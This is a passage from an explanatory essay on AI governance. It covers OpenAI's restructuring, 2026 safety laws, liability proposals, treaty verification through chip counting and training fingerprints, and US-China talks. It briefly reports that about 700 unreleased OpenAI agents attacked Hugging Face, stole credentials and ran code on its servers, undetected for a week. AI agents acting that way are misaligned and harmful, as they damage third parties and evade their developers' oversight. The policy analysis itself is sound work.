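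The restructuring also removed a cap on investors' profits that had limited how much they could gain from an enormous success. OpenAI's nonprofit received shares now worth close to $200 billion. In safety and security decisions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt releases, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk trial that it had twice formally requested a delay and met no resistance. But as of September, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board, where the others must consider shareholders' interests in nearly all other decisions.

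### Minimum standards for every rival

A law that closed both bakeries on Sundays would give each owner 3 instead of 1, and neither would have to trust the other. Similarly, AI companies could run longer safety tests without falling behind if the law required the same tests of all their competitors. The laws of 2026 do only part of this. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and The Next Web's August 2026 article on the EU's new powers.

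| Law | Main requirements | Some omissions |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Independent audits, a fixed level of safety |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Independent audits, developers with revenue of $500 million or less |
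| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties to California's, plus annual independent audits | Audits before 2028 |
| EU AI Act, with enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Testing, reduction of serious risks and incident reports for the most capable models | Military systems and, some lawyers argue, research before release |

New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is trivial for a frontier developer. The EU can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. The European Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, which might worry a developer more than the fine.

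California lets each developer write its own framework and penalises the developer for breaking it. This makes promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain considers it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. The new framework leaves out the promise to stop development at the Critical level. OpenAI had also committed to having outsiders test its models, but it now writes only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from them.

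The new framework also applies mainly to models that OpenAI deploys outside the company, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. About 700 agents took part, and OpenAI did not realise for a week that its own models were responsible. Even a 72-hour reporting deadline does little good until the developer notices the incident.

Regulators could write the minimum standards themselves, as they do for aircraft. However, nobody knows which tests would show that a superintelligence was safe, and a standard based on 2026 models might soon be out of date. Regulation also does more to limit rivalry between companies than between states. A Chinese developer that sells its models in Europe has to follow European rules, but an American or Chinese military project does not.

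### Making developers pay for the danger

Liability law can make companies count other people's losses, which they ignore in Gan's model. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that skipping a safety test saves a company $300 million but adds a 1% chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so a company that had to pay for all of it would do the test. But a company worth $20 billion can't lose more than that:

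0.01 × $20 billion = $200 million

It would therefore skip the test, because the remaining $800 million of expected damage would fall on others.

To get around this, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award extra damages for small accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. If skipping the test also carried a 10% chance of such a near miss, an $8 billion penalty would restore the missing $800 million, and the company could afford it. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify, since the agents stole credentials and ran code on its servers. A court would have to estimate how much worse the attack could have been, and experts' estimates would differ by billions of dollars.

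Weil also wants developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that expected to pay for accidents would charge careless companies more, so carelessness would cost them money every year, even without an accident. But insurers set prices from past losses, of which AI has few, and no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor operators to carry insurance but caps their liability, so the public bears some of the risk of an extreme accident.

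Liability seems most useful for hacking, accidents and other harms after which a victim can still sue in a working court. It can't make a developer pay for human extinction, although it could discourage the smaller failures that might come first. It also puts little pressure on a government project, because governments can usually limit lawsuits against themselves.

### A limit that rivals can verify

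On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also describes it as imperative to keep building smarter AI, so the proposal is not a call for a pause. The companies would need an agreed way to measure capability and some way to check their rivals' unreleased models.

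The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wants governments to impose a much longer delay. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China put off superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this "Plan A" as the least bad plan it knows of, but doesn't predict that it will happen. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that the researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence forever, but do think they can slow it down enough to prepare.

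Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI set out possible treaty terms in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, roughly a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. People could keep using existing AI.

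Inspectors could verify such a limit in three steps:

1. **Count the chips.** Few factories can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could record each chip there and follow it to its data centre.
2. **Look for hidden data centres.** Large sites need a great deal of electricity and cooling, which satellites and intelligence agencies can often detect.
3. **Check what the chips are doing.** In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips regularly save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would hand over a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the fingerprints matched.

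Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a country secretly used 1% of its registered chips for banned training and inspectors checked 300 at random, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the misused chips (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Unregistered chips are the harder problem. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach the treaty's limit, but 100,000 hidden chips would need only seven hours. Inspectors could therefore miss many small clusters without much harm, as long as they found the large ones.

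*The Manhattan Trap* argues that verification has worked when inspectors could tell a weapon from civilian technology and the weapon was not part of the ordinary economy. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. Their view is doubtful if the project uses the same data centres as commercial chatbots and coding agents, which is why the third step matters so much. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI could monitor arms control agreements and perhaps allow states to make binding commitments.

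### Cheating, better algorithms and lost benefits

A state might sign the treaty and race in secret. Imperfect verification could still deter this, but inspectors would have to find a secret project early enough for other states to respond. If the project needed three years to build AGI and inspectors usually took a year to find such projects, the other states would usually have two years to respond with sanctions, a programme of their own, or sabotage, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If the project needed only six months, inspectors would usually find it too late.

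A limit on computing also weakens as algorithms improve. If researchers halved the computing needed for a given result every six months, about the recent pace in Eth and Davidson's estimate, a training run at the limit would achieve about a thousand times as much after five years:

2¹⁰ = 1,024

A ban on large experiments would probably slow such progress. If each halving took two years instead, the gain over five years would be less than sixfold. Scher and colleagues would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. This may be necessary, but research is harder to inspect than chips, which can be counted. To enforce the ban, governments would have to watch researchers closely, and some would be tempted to extend that surveillance to other people.

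The enforcers might become dangerous themselves. An agency that could close any data centre in the world would have great power over every economy that depended on AI. The governments behind it might grant themselves exceptions, much as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty lets five states keep weapons that it forbids to other members. Inspectors might also steal secrets from the sites they inspected. Dividing the powers to inspect, punish and grant exceptions among several bodies could reduce these risks, but it would also slow decisions and give a cheater more time.

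Finally, a delay would postpone whatever good superintelligence might do. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers" and that people had to avoid the risks if they wanted the abundance. Someone can support a delay and still agree with critics who favour faster development that superintelligence would not inevitably destroy humanity.

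About 60 million people die each year. Suppose an aligned superintelligence could prevent a third of these deaths. Delaying it by ten years would mean 200 million preventable deaths, or about 2.5% of the people now alive. If the only goal were to save living people, the delay would have to lower the chance of human extinction by more than about 2.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. MIRI would expect a far larger reduction, while someone who put the whole risk at 1% should oppose the delay. The case for waiting is stronger if future generations count, but weaker if the wealth and comfort that people would miss also count.

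### Washington and Beijing in autumn 2026

When the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September, Congress was not ready to impose one. Basu (2026) called consensus on federal regulation "almost unimaginable this year" in *Washington's AI paralysis*. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Garekar judged that major legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before a serious incident. Miotti (2026) argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should not wait for another warning.

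The Trump administration rejected a slowdown but talked to China. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out export controls on chips. Five days later Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, and the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Beijing responded favourably, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

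The U.S. and Chinese governments used different names for the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides would use Trump's preferred term for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese State Council's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still called it an "AI Dialogue". Some people want a treaty banning superintelligence, which would be hard to negotiate while one side used that word for AI in general.

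Before another Trump–Xi meeting in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither country committed to slowing down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public explanation of who would staff the US–China warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

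Shared testing methods could eventually help two governments define a limit, because the governments would have to agree on how to measure a model's capability. But neither side could use these methods to find out whether the other is holding back. An incident channel wouldn't show that either, though it might keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. On 7 December Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, called for an immediate pause on developing advanced models and building data centres, and for a halt to chip sales to China (Popli, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Halting those sales might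 let American companies pause for longer without losing their lead, but Beijing might see it as another move in the race.
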